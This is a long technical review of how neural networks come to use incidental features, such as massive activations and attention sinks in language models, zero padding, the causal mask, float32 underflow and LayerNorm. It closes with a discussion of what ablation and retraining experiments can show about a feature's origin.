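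Before each attention layer, RMSNorm makes the spike nearly constant across the tokens that have one. The four largest magnitudes that Mingjie Sun and colleagues recorded at one point in LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Suppose the first two belong to one token and the other two to another. Dividing by the root mean square gives about 55 and 33 for both tokens, ignoring signs and learned multipliers, even though one spike was more than three times as large as the other. An ordinary channel of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004 in the token with the larger spike. The attention heads therefore receive almost the same few large values from every spike token, with nearly all information about the particular word removed.

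Keys computed from such vectors vary in only one or two dimensions and hardly change from text to text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token gets the highest attention score at almost every position and becomes a sink. In other heads, the queries are no closer to this key than to the others, and attention depends on content.

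Zeroing an outlier also shrinks the RMSNorm divisor, which enlarges the token's other channels, as in the earlier four-channel example. The collapse that Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw when they zeroed the outliers therefore doesn't measure how much the model uses the constant itself.

### One direction or one channel

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the first step of this account. They compared the input and output of SiLU on the first token in six models. The two were similar enough to justify ignoring SiLU only in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, their cosine similarity was 0.23.

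They propose instead that a single channel of the feed-forward block's input triggers the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. To test this, they fed the block random vectors. When they moved the largest value into channel 894, spikes of up to about 400 appeared in the output. Moving it into channel 0 or 1742 produced none.

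When one input channel has a very large value x, SiLU passes some of the block's internal values through almost intact and sets others close to zero. The values that pass through are proportional to x, and they are multiplied by a vector that is also proportional to x. The output therefore grows as x² even though SiLU doesn't leave every value unchanged, and it grows along a fixed direction that depends only on the weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this direction is almost exactly one column of W_down, whose largest entries are in the spike channels.

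The two explanations are similar, since a single channel is also a direction. They differ on whether the other channels matter, and an experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that they do. The team overwrote channel 894 of the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token normally received 89%, and its share stayed near that level at every value down to −2.5. It fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below.

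In one example from Mao and colleagues, ordinary tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in this channel, so giving the first token an ordinary value, or even zero, would have left its sink intact. A strongly negative value can switch the sink off, but the sink doesn't need the high value that was supposed to trigger it. This fits several channels contributing to a direction better than it fits one channel acting as the trigger. The spike may also have shrunk while the sink survived, since they report the spike only at the extreme settings of 25 and −25.

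In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also attribute part of the effect to the normalisation before the feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, the learned multipliers of one RMSNorm enlarge the first token much more than the others, because its largest values fall in channels with large multipliers. The block then does most of the amplification.

None of this explains why training singles out particular channels, a question Mao and colleagues leave open. The optimiser may be part of the answer. Plain gradient descent treats all directions in the residual stream alike, but optimisers such as Adam rescale the update to each weight separately, which gives individual channels a special status. According to Shangwen Sun and colleagues, Kaul and colleagues linked the joint appearance of spikes and sinks to such adaptive optimisers in 2024 and designed a variant, OrthoAdam,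 in response.

### Training without spikes or sinks

Shangwen Sun and colleagues then trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, although the step count and batch size in their appendix give only 10 billion when multiplied. They define a sink as a token in the first half of a 64-token input that receives more than 30% of a head's attention on average. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads that have a sink.

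| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation, at the output of each block (sandwich norm) | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel, set by the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each channel, the same for every input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
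| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Long contexts only (loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120) | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Sandwich norm limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one cannot shrink the others. Both changes greatly reduced massive activations and left perplexity about the same or slightly better, but the sinks remained. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink but marked it differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues note that *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) had already found that DynamicTanh prevents massive activations.

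Large spikes are therefore replaceable in a 7-billion-parameter model, as the GPT-2 experiment had suggested for a much smaller one. Yet in the ablations, zeroing a handful of spikes ruined a finished model of the same size. The smaller differences in perplexity deserve less weight, because the table has only one figure for each design and models trained from different random starts would vary somewhat.

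Spikes can also form without the gated feed-forward block, although the block makes them larger and more sudden. In another set of runs, the team replaced the feed-forward blocks with single linear layers, which cannot square their inputs, or with more attention. Spikes of 688 and 637 still formed, building up over several layers, and most heads had sinks.

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that spikes exist to make sinks. The model in that row was trained only on predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of preceding text. Few of its heads had sinks, but its largest activation was eleven times the baseline. If gradient descent enlarged spikes only because they helped to create sinks, a model with so few sinks should have small spikes or none. Together with the results for sandwich norm and DynamicTanh, this means that spikes and sinks can each be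 prominent without the other. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually appear together because of incidental features of the standard design.

The last row alone does not support so strong a conclusion. The team measured sinks on 64-token inputs, but this model's training loss ignored the first thousand or so positions. The measurement therefore covers only positions where training did not reward good predictions, and heads might still have sinks further into a long text. A sink ratio of 8.0% is also still about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, and those heads may use the spikes.

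A spike's size is also a poor guide to its importance. Once a spike dominates its token, RMSNorm produces almost the same vector whether the spike is 4,000 or 40,000, so further growth barely changes the input to the attention heads. Turning off weight decay more than tripled the size of the spikes while the sink ratio fell, and doubling the training data halved their size while the sink ratio rose. The figure of 42,365 shows that something other than the demand for sinks affects how large spikes become, though sinks may still have helped produce them.

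The hybrid models offer better evidence that attention is involved. Su and colleagues tracked the main sink token through ten models with different kinds of linear attention. In each stretch of linear layers before a softmax layer, the token's activations peaked immediately before the softmax layer at least 99.4% of the time. When they trained models with a single softmax layer at an early, middle or late depth, the spike moved with that layer.

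In these models, gradients from the softmax layer probably build up the spike in the layers before it, because the spike's location depends on which type of attention comes next. That location would hardly depend on the attention type if spikes were merely values that accumulate in the residual stream. If so, the spike would be an adaptation for supplying the softmax layer with a constant. The residual stream that only adds and the divisor that all channels share would be the incidental part, since they make a spike a convenient way to supply that constant.

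### Whether attention needs sinks

Sinks themselves may be useful because an attention head cannot switch off. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes two examples from earlier work. Barbero and colleagues (2025) reported a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues (2024) reported one in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token on encyclopaedia text. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks let a model control how much information passes between tokens, since attention to the first token doesn't mix in content from the others.

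Ran-Milo modelled this behaviour with a task simple enough for a proof. Each sequence contains one trigger token at a random position. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. He proved that a single softmax attention layer can get arbitrarily close to solving this task only if it gives nearly all its attention to the first token at every position except the trigger.

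The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at a position where the output must be zero, the head gives a substantial share of its attention to an ordinary token.
2. The output can stay near zero only if that token's value vector is near zero, at least for a sizeable set of possible tokens.
3. Because token contents vary continuously, this set contains two tokens that differ noticeably in one channel and agree in the rest.
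4. Put each of them just before a trigger. The two correct averages differ, but the head reads almost nothing from either token and cannot produce both.

The problem doesn't arise for the first token because the model never needs any information from it. Its value vector can be zero, so attending to it adds nothing to the attention head's output.

The theorem assumes that the first token carries a distinguishing marker and no content of its own, and that the contents of the other tokens are independent of one another. It concerns the worst error over all inputs, not the average. It covers models with only attention and no feed-forward blocks, normalisation, gates or residual connections. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. The low sink ratio of the model trained on long contexts is therefore not a counterexample, even if its task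 is similar enough for the theorem to apply.

Softmax makes the sink necessary here. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to one. Ran-Milo proved that ReLU attention can solve the same task without attending to the first token. In small models with two or four layers, trained with residual connections, the softmax versions developed sinks in many heads and the ReLU versions developed none.

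If real heads work this way, a sink is an adaptation to a constraint, because gradient descent builds it to give the head an off state. That wouldn't explain the massive activations. In Ran-Milo's task, the first token already carries a marker that a head can detect. In a language model, a spike is one way to provide such a marker, and the model with DynamicTanh learned another.

Real heads probably don't need an output of exactly zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) relaxes this requirement by training small models to reduce attention's contribution for certain tokens by a chosen amount. Sinks became stronger as the required contribution approached zero, but they also appeared when the task required only partial suppression. The paper also examines a different use of concentrated attention, called broadcast, in which one token supplies a substantial update to the others. Showing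 that a head is idle therefore requires checking how much it reads from the token it attends to, as well as how heavily it attends to it.

If sinks serve as an off switch, a model with a better switch should rely on them less. Qiu and colleagues proposed such a switch in 2025, a gate that multiplies the output of attention, and the gating rows in the table use this design. When the gate depended on the current token's vector, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5%. A learned gate that stayed the same for every input barely lowered it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues infer that sinks act as a gate that responds to the input, and that models stop relying on them when they have a real one. A single gate shared by all heads lowered the ratio only to 31.2%, presumably because different heads need to be off at different times.

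Gates don't always remove sinks, though. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that in a model with only 124 million parameters, both versions with gates alone kept a sink on the first token. Adding a "sink logit" worked much better. This is an extra score in the softmax that belongs to no real token, so the head can assign attention to it instead. Attention to the first token fell to 0.5%, and most of what it lost went to the sink logit. The first token's value vectors, which tend to be small in models with sinks, were almost as long as those of later tokens. This suggests that their small size was an adjustment to the token's role as a sink. The two studies differ in model size and possibly in the form of the gates, so it isn't clear why only one found that gates were enough.

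Su and colleagues found that gates on the softmax layers of the hybrid models made the spikes much smaller but didn't eliminate them. The spikes also remain in Qwen3.5, a released model family with gates on its softmax layers.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) separates methods that give the model an explicit substitute for sinks, such as gates and learned attention biases, from methods that try to remove the cause, such as changes to softmax. Both approaches alter the conditions under which Ran-Milo's theorem holds. The theorem assumes softmax attention without gates, whereas Shangwen Sun and colleagues compare the standard design with alternatives that include gates. Ran-Milo's claim that sinks are necessary is therefore compatible with their finding that a model can do without most of them.

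Shi, Wang and colleagues argue that sinks are useful but too rigid. They masked some of the channels that RMSNorm enlarges most before attention, which weakened the sinks without removing them. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B with the mask scored 54.32% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 53.77% without it, and 87.54% compared with 86.69% on a set of science questions. These gains are small, and the model's other weights had developed with sinks in place. The results suggest that this model does slightly better with weaker sinks, but they are not evidence that a model trained without sinks would lack anything.

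## Other by-products that trained or evolved systems put to use

It is hard to say where massive activations and high-norm tokens came from because they develop during training. Engineers put some other features into a system before training, for a stated purpose, so the origin of those features is known. If a network later relies on such a feature for something else, researchers need to show only the new use.

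### Zeros around an image

Convolutional networks, the usual image models before vision transformers, slide small filters over a picture. A typical filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and has the same weights everywhere, so it should respond to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. At the edge of the picture, part of the filter extends past it. Engineers therefore surround each layer's input with zeros, a technique called zero padding, so that the layer's output stays the same size as its input.

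A filter that overlaps the zeros around the border gives a slightly different output from one in the middle of the picture. The next layer's filters pick up this difference one step further in, so information about the border can spread across the picture layer by layer. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this information in two networks trained to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained one small layer to turn the network's internal values into a map whose values rise steadily from left to right. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps, where 1 is perfect.

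| What the added layer reads | Photographs | Plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels alone | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A white image contains no clue to position, so the position information must come from the networks themselves. Removing the padding from VGG16 without changing its weights lowered the score on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Padding is evidently a major source of the information, though perhaps not the only one.

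To find out whether networks use it, Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG networks from scratch with and without padding. On segmentation, the score without padding was 12.3%, compared with 23.1% with it. But without padding every layer trims the edges, and the network ends up with a smaller, coarser map. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, measured how much this matters. They pasted small pictures at random places on a plain canvas and trained networks to label every pixel:

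| Version of VGG-11 | Final map | Score on black canvas | Score on white canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | 7 × 7 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| No padding | 3 × 3 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| No padding, resolution restored | 7 × 7 | 61.9 | 49.2 |

Most of the drop in performance came from the lost resolution. When resolution is restored, networks without padding score 2.2 points lower on a black canvas and 9.4 points lower on a white one. The black canvas is made of zeros, so it probably provides much the same cue as the padding. The 2020 comparison therefore overstates how much networks need padding for position, although they do seem to use it.

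Zero padding is also a better position cue than other kinds of padding. In a smaller network, the position score was 0.41 with zero padding and 0.20 with none. Copying the nearby pixels into the border gave 0.22 and reflecting them gave 0.21, presumably because such a border looks like more of the same picture. Training can also strengthen the cue, which in biological terms looks like secondary adaptation. A VGG network trained for segmentation, where position is useful, scored 0.98 on the original test, while the one trained for classification scored 0.74.

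Later work has found the same cue elsewhere. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives even a layer that averages over the whole image, because different channels encode different positions. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) includes padding in its account of how image generators work. A pixel whose surroundings contain zeros must be near an edge, so the model should draw only on training patches that overlapped the edge in the same way.

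Zero padding can help with one task and hinder another. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) replaced the zeros with predicted pixel values in networks that sharpen images. The results improved slightly, especially near the borders. The networks had learned to compensate for the errors that each kind of padding causes, but the slightly worse overall result with zeros suggests that compensating for zero padding takes up more of a network's capacity. According to the paper, a network without zero padding might need another source of location information.

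### Word order from the causal mask

Attention on its own ignores order, so a transformer with no position information and no masking treats a string and all its reorderings alike (*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, 2025). Engineers usually add position encodings, which mark where each token is. Language models also have a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Its purpose is to let the model train on predicting every token of a text at once without access to the answers.

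In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal and masked language models with and without position encodings. The causal models had 1.3 billion parameters. The masked models fill in blanks and, despite their name, have no causal mask. The table gives perplexities, which are comparable only within a column because the tasks differ.

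| Position encoding | Causal model | Fill-in-the-blank model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vector for each position | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed sine and cosine waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi (penalty on attention to distant tokens) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without position encodings, the causal model performed almost as well as the one with learned position vectors, while the model without a causal mask failed completely. The two kinds of model differ in more than the mask, but no other difference seems likely to matter this much. The mask doesn't fully replace position encodings, since ALiBi did noticeably better.

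Haviv and colleagues also tested whether the model without encodings used word order. When they shuffled all the tokens before a given token, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. So the model depends on order, though the test doesn't show whether it uses absolute position or simpler facts, such as which of two words came first. A probe could predict absolute position from the model within four layers, and by the middle layers it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned vectors.

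They conjectured that the model works out how many tokens each token can see. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found that this takes no training at all. They fed random vectors into a transformer with random weights, trained only a probe, and could still recover position. With small random weights, all attention scores are nearly equal, so a head at position m outputs roughly the average of m value vectors. Averages over more random vectors vary less. The variance of each channel of the attention output is

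d²σ⁴/m

where d is the number of channels and σ the standard deviation of the random weights. With their settings, d = 768 and σ = 0.02, this is about 0.094 at the first position, 0.0094 at the tenth and 0.0002 at the 512th. The curve flattens out, which may be why late positions are harder to tell apart. If every token can see the whole text, the variance is the same everywhere and carries no information.

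In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed a second cue to position. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their outputs are similar. In the simplest case, with equal attention weights and orthogonal value vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the outputs at an earlier position m and a later position n is √(m/n). This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, but 0.71 for 10 and 20.

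In real models, Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance. In untrained models set up for an addition task, it happened 47% of the time before the first layer and 99% after it. In trained models, it happened 95% of the time after the first layer and 85% after the last. The lengths of the vectors, which reflect the variance, were a less reliable guide in trained models, and in one example their order had reversed by the last layer. Chi and colleagues had likewise found their pattern intact in the lowest layer of a trained model but not higher up.

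Both cues exist before the first training step, so gradient descent cannot have created them. Such direct evidence that a structure is incidental is rare. There is less evidence about which cue a trained model uses, because a probe can detect either. Settling that would require an ablation that removes one cue and leaves the other intact.

The mask also matters in models that do have position encodings. With RoPE, a common kind, position affects attention scores only through the distance between two tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens, and this sum includes more tokens at later positions, so absolute position still affects attention. To estimate the mask's share, the paper removes it from trained models without changing the weights. Any remaining access to absolute position must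 come from the residual stream, though the paper treats this split as approximate because removing the mask also changes the other activations.

### Arithmetic that is not quite linear

A network needs nonlinear steps between its layers because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an exception that comes from how computers store numbers. The smallest ordinary positive value in the 32-bit float32 format is 2⁻¹²⁶. Some hardware can represent smaller numbers, but TensorFlow, the software used here, rounded them to zero in most operations, an effect called underflow.

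Even addition then depends on the order of the terms when the values are close to zero. For example, the exact sum of 2.5u, −1.6u and u is 1.9u. Adding the first two gives 0.9u, which becomes zero, and adding the third gives u. Adding the last two first gives −0.6u, which also becomes zero, leaving a total of 2.5u.

OpenAI built a purely linear network and scaled its activations down into this range. The usual training method couldn't exploit the rounding, because it computes slopes from each layer's formula, which is linear. The researcher, Jakob Foerster, used evolution strategies, which estimate the slopes by making random changes to the weights and measuring the results. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 96.7% of test images correctly, compared with 92% when it was trained in the usual way.

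The post reports no removal test, such as running the finished weights in a number format that can represent far smaller values, where the network should become linear again. The case for underflow therefore rests mainly on mathematics. Evolution strategies reached over 99% accuracy on the training images, and a strictly linear network has little room to improve that much on the 94% reached by the usual method. The result also shows that an optimiser can co-opt a by-product only if it can detect the by-product's effect on the loss. Gradient descent can use padding or a mask because the gradients take them into account.

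### Normalisation and confidence

Engineers add LayerNorm to keep activations at a steady scale, which makes training more stable. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that language models also use the last LayerNorm to adjust how confident their predictions are.

After that LayerNorm, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The unembedding almost ignores certain directions. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write mainly in those directions, so they should have hardly any effect on the output. But they do make the vector longer, and LayerNorm divides by its length. Let h be the part of the vector that the unembedding reads, n the part it ignores, at right angles to h, and W the unembedding. Leaving out LayerNorm's other steps, the scores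 are proportional to

W h / √(|h|² + |n|²)

A larger n shrinks every score by the same factor. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 87%. Halving the scores reduces this to 67%, but the first token is still the most likely.

The researchers replaced the activations of last-layer neurons with their means over 4,000 tokens. Doing this to one group, the entropy neurons, changed the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) but rarely changed the top prediction. The effect depended on LayerNorm. Neurons that lower confidence improved a model's performance when it was wrong and worsened it when it was right. Entropy neurons also held down confidence when the models continued repeated text.

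Researchers have since removed LayerNorm from finished models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) was an early report, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Removing every LayerNorm at once destabilises the model, so the 2025 team removed them one at a time while continuing to train, and added a penalty to keep the scale of the activations consistent from token to token. The resulting models had only slightly higher losses than ordinary GPT-2 models fine-tuned for the same number of steps. GPT-2 therefore depends heavily on LayerNorm, but fine-tuning at the end of training can almost fully replace it. This doesn't show whether a model could have trained well without LayerNorm from the start.

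The small remaining gap did not close with longer fine-tuning. One possible reason is that an entropy neuron has no effect without LayerNorm if it writes only to directions the unembedding doesn't read. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) provides a rough check, because it includes a version of GPT-2 that keeps only the last LayerNorm. This version could still regulate confidence through that LayerNorm, but its losses were in the same range as those of the models with no LayerNorm. This counts somewhat against the explanation, though not decisively, because the two teams used different removal procedures and the remaining gap was small to begin with.

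### Cells connected to nothing

The oldest case is an evolved circuit, not a neural network. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used artificial evolution to configure a chip made of small logic cells. Software can set what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. This was difficult because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and the wave cycles the circuit had to time last about 100,000 times as long.

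Thompson started with 50 random configurations, each 1,800 bits long. He loaded each onto the real chip and scored it by how far its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The highest-scoring configurations had the most offspring, with recombination and random mutations. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

He then looked for cells that didn't matter. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value and kept it that way if performance did not suffer. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without harming performance. Some of them had no path of connections to the output. Fixing most of these had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing one of them severely degraded performance, even though no other cell received its output, but two signals did pass through that cell on their way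 elsewhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

He also moved the evolved population to a different corner of the chip, where the cells were nominally identical. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, though another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit had come to rely on physical details of one patch of silicon, but evolution could quickly adapt the population to a new patch.

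The experiment does not show that the stray influence was ever an improvement. The other cells evolved in its presence and may only have adjusted to it, as steroid receptors adjusted to being paired. One test would be to evolve a circuit from the start with the influencing cells fixed and see whether it performs as well.

### Which route to exaptation

Each of these cases could go under either of Gould and Vrba's two routes to exaptation, from an earlier use or from none, depending on what one takes the feature to be:

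| Designed feature | What engineers wanted from it | What else came with it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | Outputs the same size as inputs | Unusual values near the border |
| Causal mask | No access to later tokens | Averages over more tokens at later positions |
| float32 | Numbers that fit into 32 bits | Tiny results that become zero |
| LayerNorm | Activations at a steady scale | Scores that shrink when the vector grows in an unread direction |
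| Logic cells | Logical operations | Physical influence on neighbouring cells |

The padding or the mask as a whole fits the first route, like a feather that kept an animal warm before it helped with flight. The properties in the last column fit the second. They are spandrels, because nobody wanted them, and they meet Buss and colleagues' requirement that anyone who proposes a by-product identify what produced it. The first description is more natural for padding, the mask and LayerNorm, because they are discrete parts that engineers chose and they still do their original jobs. Thompson's stray coupling is the best example of the second, because chip designers try to keep such effects too small to matter.

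Both descriptions use the biological term loosely, because no single process corresponds to natural selection. Engineers made the first choice, and gradient descent or artificial evolution produced the second use.

A more serious objection to calling the padding or the mask an exaptation is that training cannot change either one, which makes them more like parts of the environment than traits. Gravity, for example, is not an exaptation, even though a plant's ability to sense it is an adaptation. By the same reasoning, the weights that detect the border are ordinary adaptations to images surrounded by zeros. The chip's physics was also fixed, though evolution did set the configuration of the cells that used it.

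The objection is weaker if designers count as part of the process, because they can change the padding and the mask, and they tend to keep what works. An engineer who tries several kinds of padding and keeps the one that gives the most accurate network may be choosing zeros for their position cue without knowing it. Designers can also rely on the mask deliberately. Chi and colleagues took their results as a reason to leave out position encodings, and anyone who follows that advice is relying on the mask for word order. Larson and colleagues would then call this use of the mask an exaptation, since somebody decided on it.

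## What ablation can and cannot show

Researchers who study massive activations or high-norm tokens often have only the finished network and the means to train another. They can then measure two things:

D = loss(ablated) − loss(intact)

R = loss(retrained without the feature) − loss(intact)

D is the network's dependence on the feature. R, the retraining gap, is close to zero if the feature is easy to replace. Each can be high or near zero, and every combination is compatible with more than one history:

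| D | R | If the feature began as a by-product | If it arose because it lowered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | The network came to use it, but something else could have done the job | It was one of several good solutions |
| High | High | The network came to use it, and nothing else available does the job as well | It was the only good solution available |
| Near zero | Near zero | Nothing uses it, or other parts cover for its loss | It is obsolete, or other parts cover for its loss |
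| Near zero | High | It happened to make learning easier | It did a job early in training that no longer needs doing |

The toy model's constant channel had a D of about 3.92 and an R of zero, and it was incidental by construction. But a feature that gradient descent built for its present role will show the same pattern if training could have found another equally good solution. A high R doesn't reveal a feature's origin either. A language model without position encodings depends on the causal mask for word order, and nothing else in the model can replace it, although engineers added the mask to hide later tokens.

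More precise measurements would not reveal a feature's origin. Two training runs could in principle reach exactly the same weights by different routes, one by co-opting a by-product and the other by building the feature for its use. Every ablation would give the same D in both networks. R would also be the same, because retraining starts afresh regardless of how the original network developed.

The last row of the table looks paradoxical because, if D is near zero, the ablated network already performs well without the feature. If training always found the best weights available, R could never exceed D. When R does exceed D, either the feature helped training reach a good solution or the retraining run was unlucky. Runs from different random starts differ slightly, so a small R is weak evidence that the feature helped unless researchers repeat the training several times.

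### The same component with and without a substitute

Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured both quantities on the same networks, using lost accuracy instead of loss. The networks were convolutional and had to label every position in simulated genomes, where the same label usually continues for a long stretch. Tian removed the blocks that let the network's filters reach further along the sequence. The five versions differed only in their normalisation:

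| Normalisation | Where its statistics come from | Accuracy lost by ablation | Accuracy lost by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.425 | 0.374 |
| Per position | One position | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| Batch | Fixed after training | 0.466 | 0.369 |
| Instance | The whole sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 |
| Group | The whole sequence | 0.410 | 0.045 |

In the last two versions, normalisation gives every position a rough summary of the whole sequence, including parts that no filter reaches. When labels run long, that summary supplies most of the context the network needs. A network trained without the long-range blocks gets the summary from its remaining normalisation layers, but the ablated network cannot, because the removed blocks contained some of its normalisation layers and the remaining weights had adjusted to having them.

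The discrepancy was even larger on real human genomes, where ablation gave 0.292 and retraining gave 0.018. All these figures come from three runs each, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact ratios.

The blocks were the same in all five versions and were there for the same reason, but R still varied about ninefold depending on what else the network contained. R therefore measures the available substitutes and is poor evidence of why a component exists.

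Ablation can also distort a trend. As Tian made the task harder, the share of above-chance accuracy that survived removing only the longest-reach blocks fell from 79% to 28%. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%. The trained networks depended more on those blocks as the task got harder, even though the task hardly required them to. From ablation alone, one would wrongly conclude that harder versions of the task need much more long-range filtering.

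### Dependence on an arbitrary choice

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it answered the rest.

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. It combines the rotations for the two inputs a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is close to

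Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over the frequencies the network uses, and αₖ is the strength of each. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but a single frequency doesn't separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so a network that uses both can easily reject it.

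There are 56 distinct frequencies, and each network uses only a few. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in their random starts:

| Run | Frequencies used | Loss, intact | Loss without these frequencies | Loss with only these frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.00000024 | 5.3 | 0.00000007 |
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.00000021 | 6.5 | 0.00000006 |
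| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 0.00000021 | 11 | 0.00000006 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 0.00000021 | 6.7 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 0.00000023 | 6.8 | 0.00000006 |

In the main run, the 5.3 comes from removing the frequencies one step earlier in the computation. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so each network does worse than guessing without the frequencies it uses. Removing all the other frequencies slightly lowers its loss.

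The five runs use 17 different frequencies, and none appears in more than two runs. In the main network, ablating any one of its five frequencies raised the loss significantly. Yet none of the other runs used frequencies 14, 35 or 41, and they reached about the same loss. R should therefore be near zero for each of these three. This evidence is indirect, because the other networks happened to learn different frequencies and nobody blocked one during training.

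Frequency 14 is an adaptation in Williams's sense, because gradient descent strengthened it for the role it now plays. The network appears to use 14 rather than 15 by an accident of its starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) analyses how this happens in a simpler two-layer network. Each neuron starts with a little of every frequency, but one grows exponentially faster than the rest and soon dominates. It is the frequency that is largest at the start and whose phase in the neuron's input weights best matches its phase in the output weights.

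However, He and colleagues' network as a whole doesn't depend on an arbitrary selection of frequencies. They trained 512 neurons on every possible pair of inputs with a modulus of 23, for which there are 11 frequencies. The starting weights decided which neuron got which frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11. Whether a network comes to rely on an arbitrary few must therefore depend on details such as its width, the amount of data and the strength of weight decay.

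Other work has found that a few frequencies usually dominate. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports this for addition, while networks trained on modular multiplication more often have weights biased towards sines or towards cosines. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used a modulus of 31 and counted how many of the strongest input frequencies a network needs to recover 95% of its accuracy. The average was 6.7 with ordinary training and 9.3 with DFC, an alternative learning rule. The learning rule evidently affects how many frequencies a network depends on, even on the same task.

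Nanda and colleagues' experiments also show how something can matter during training but not afterwards. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks memorised the training pairs and did not generalise to new ones. Turning weight decay off after training changes nothing, because it acts only when the weights are updated. Weight decay is a procedure, not a feature of the network, but a feature that helped only with learning would also have a near-zero D and a high R.

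### What goes in the feature's place

D also depends on the method of ablation. Suppose a feature has the value a, with mean μ and variance σ² across inputs, and later layers need that value exactly, so that the loss is the squared difference between a and whatever replaces it. The average losses are then:

- Zero ablation: μ² + σ²
- Mean ablation: σ²
- Resampling ablation: 2σ²

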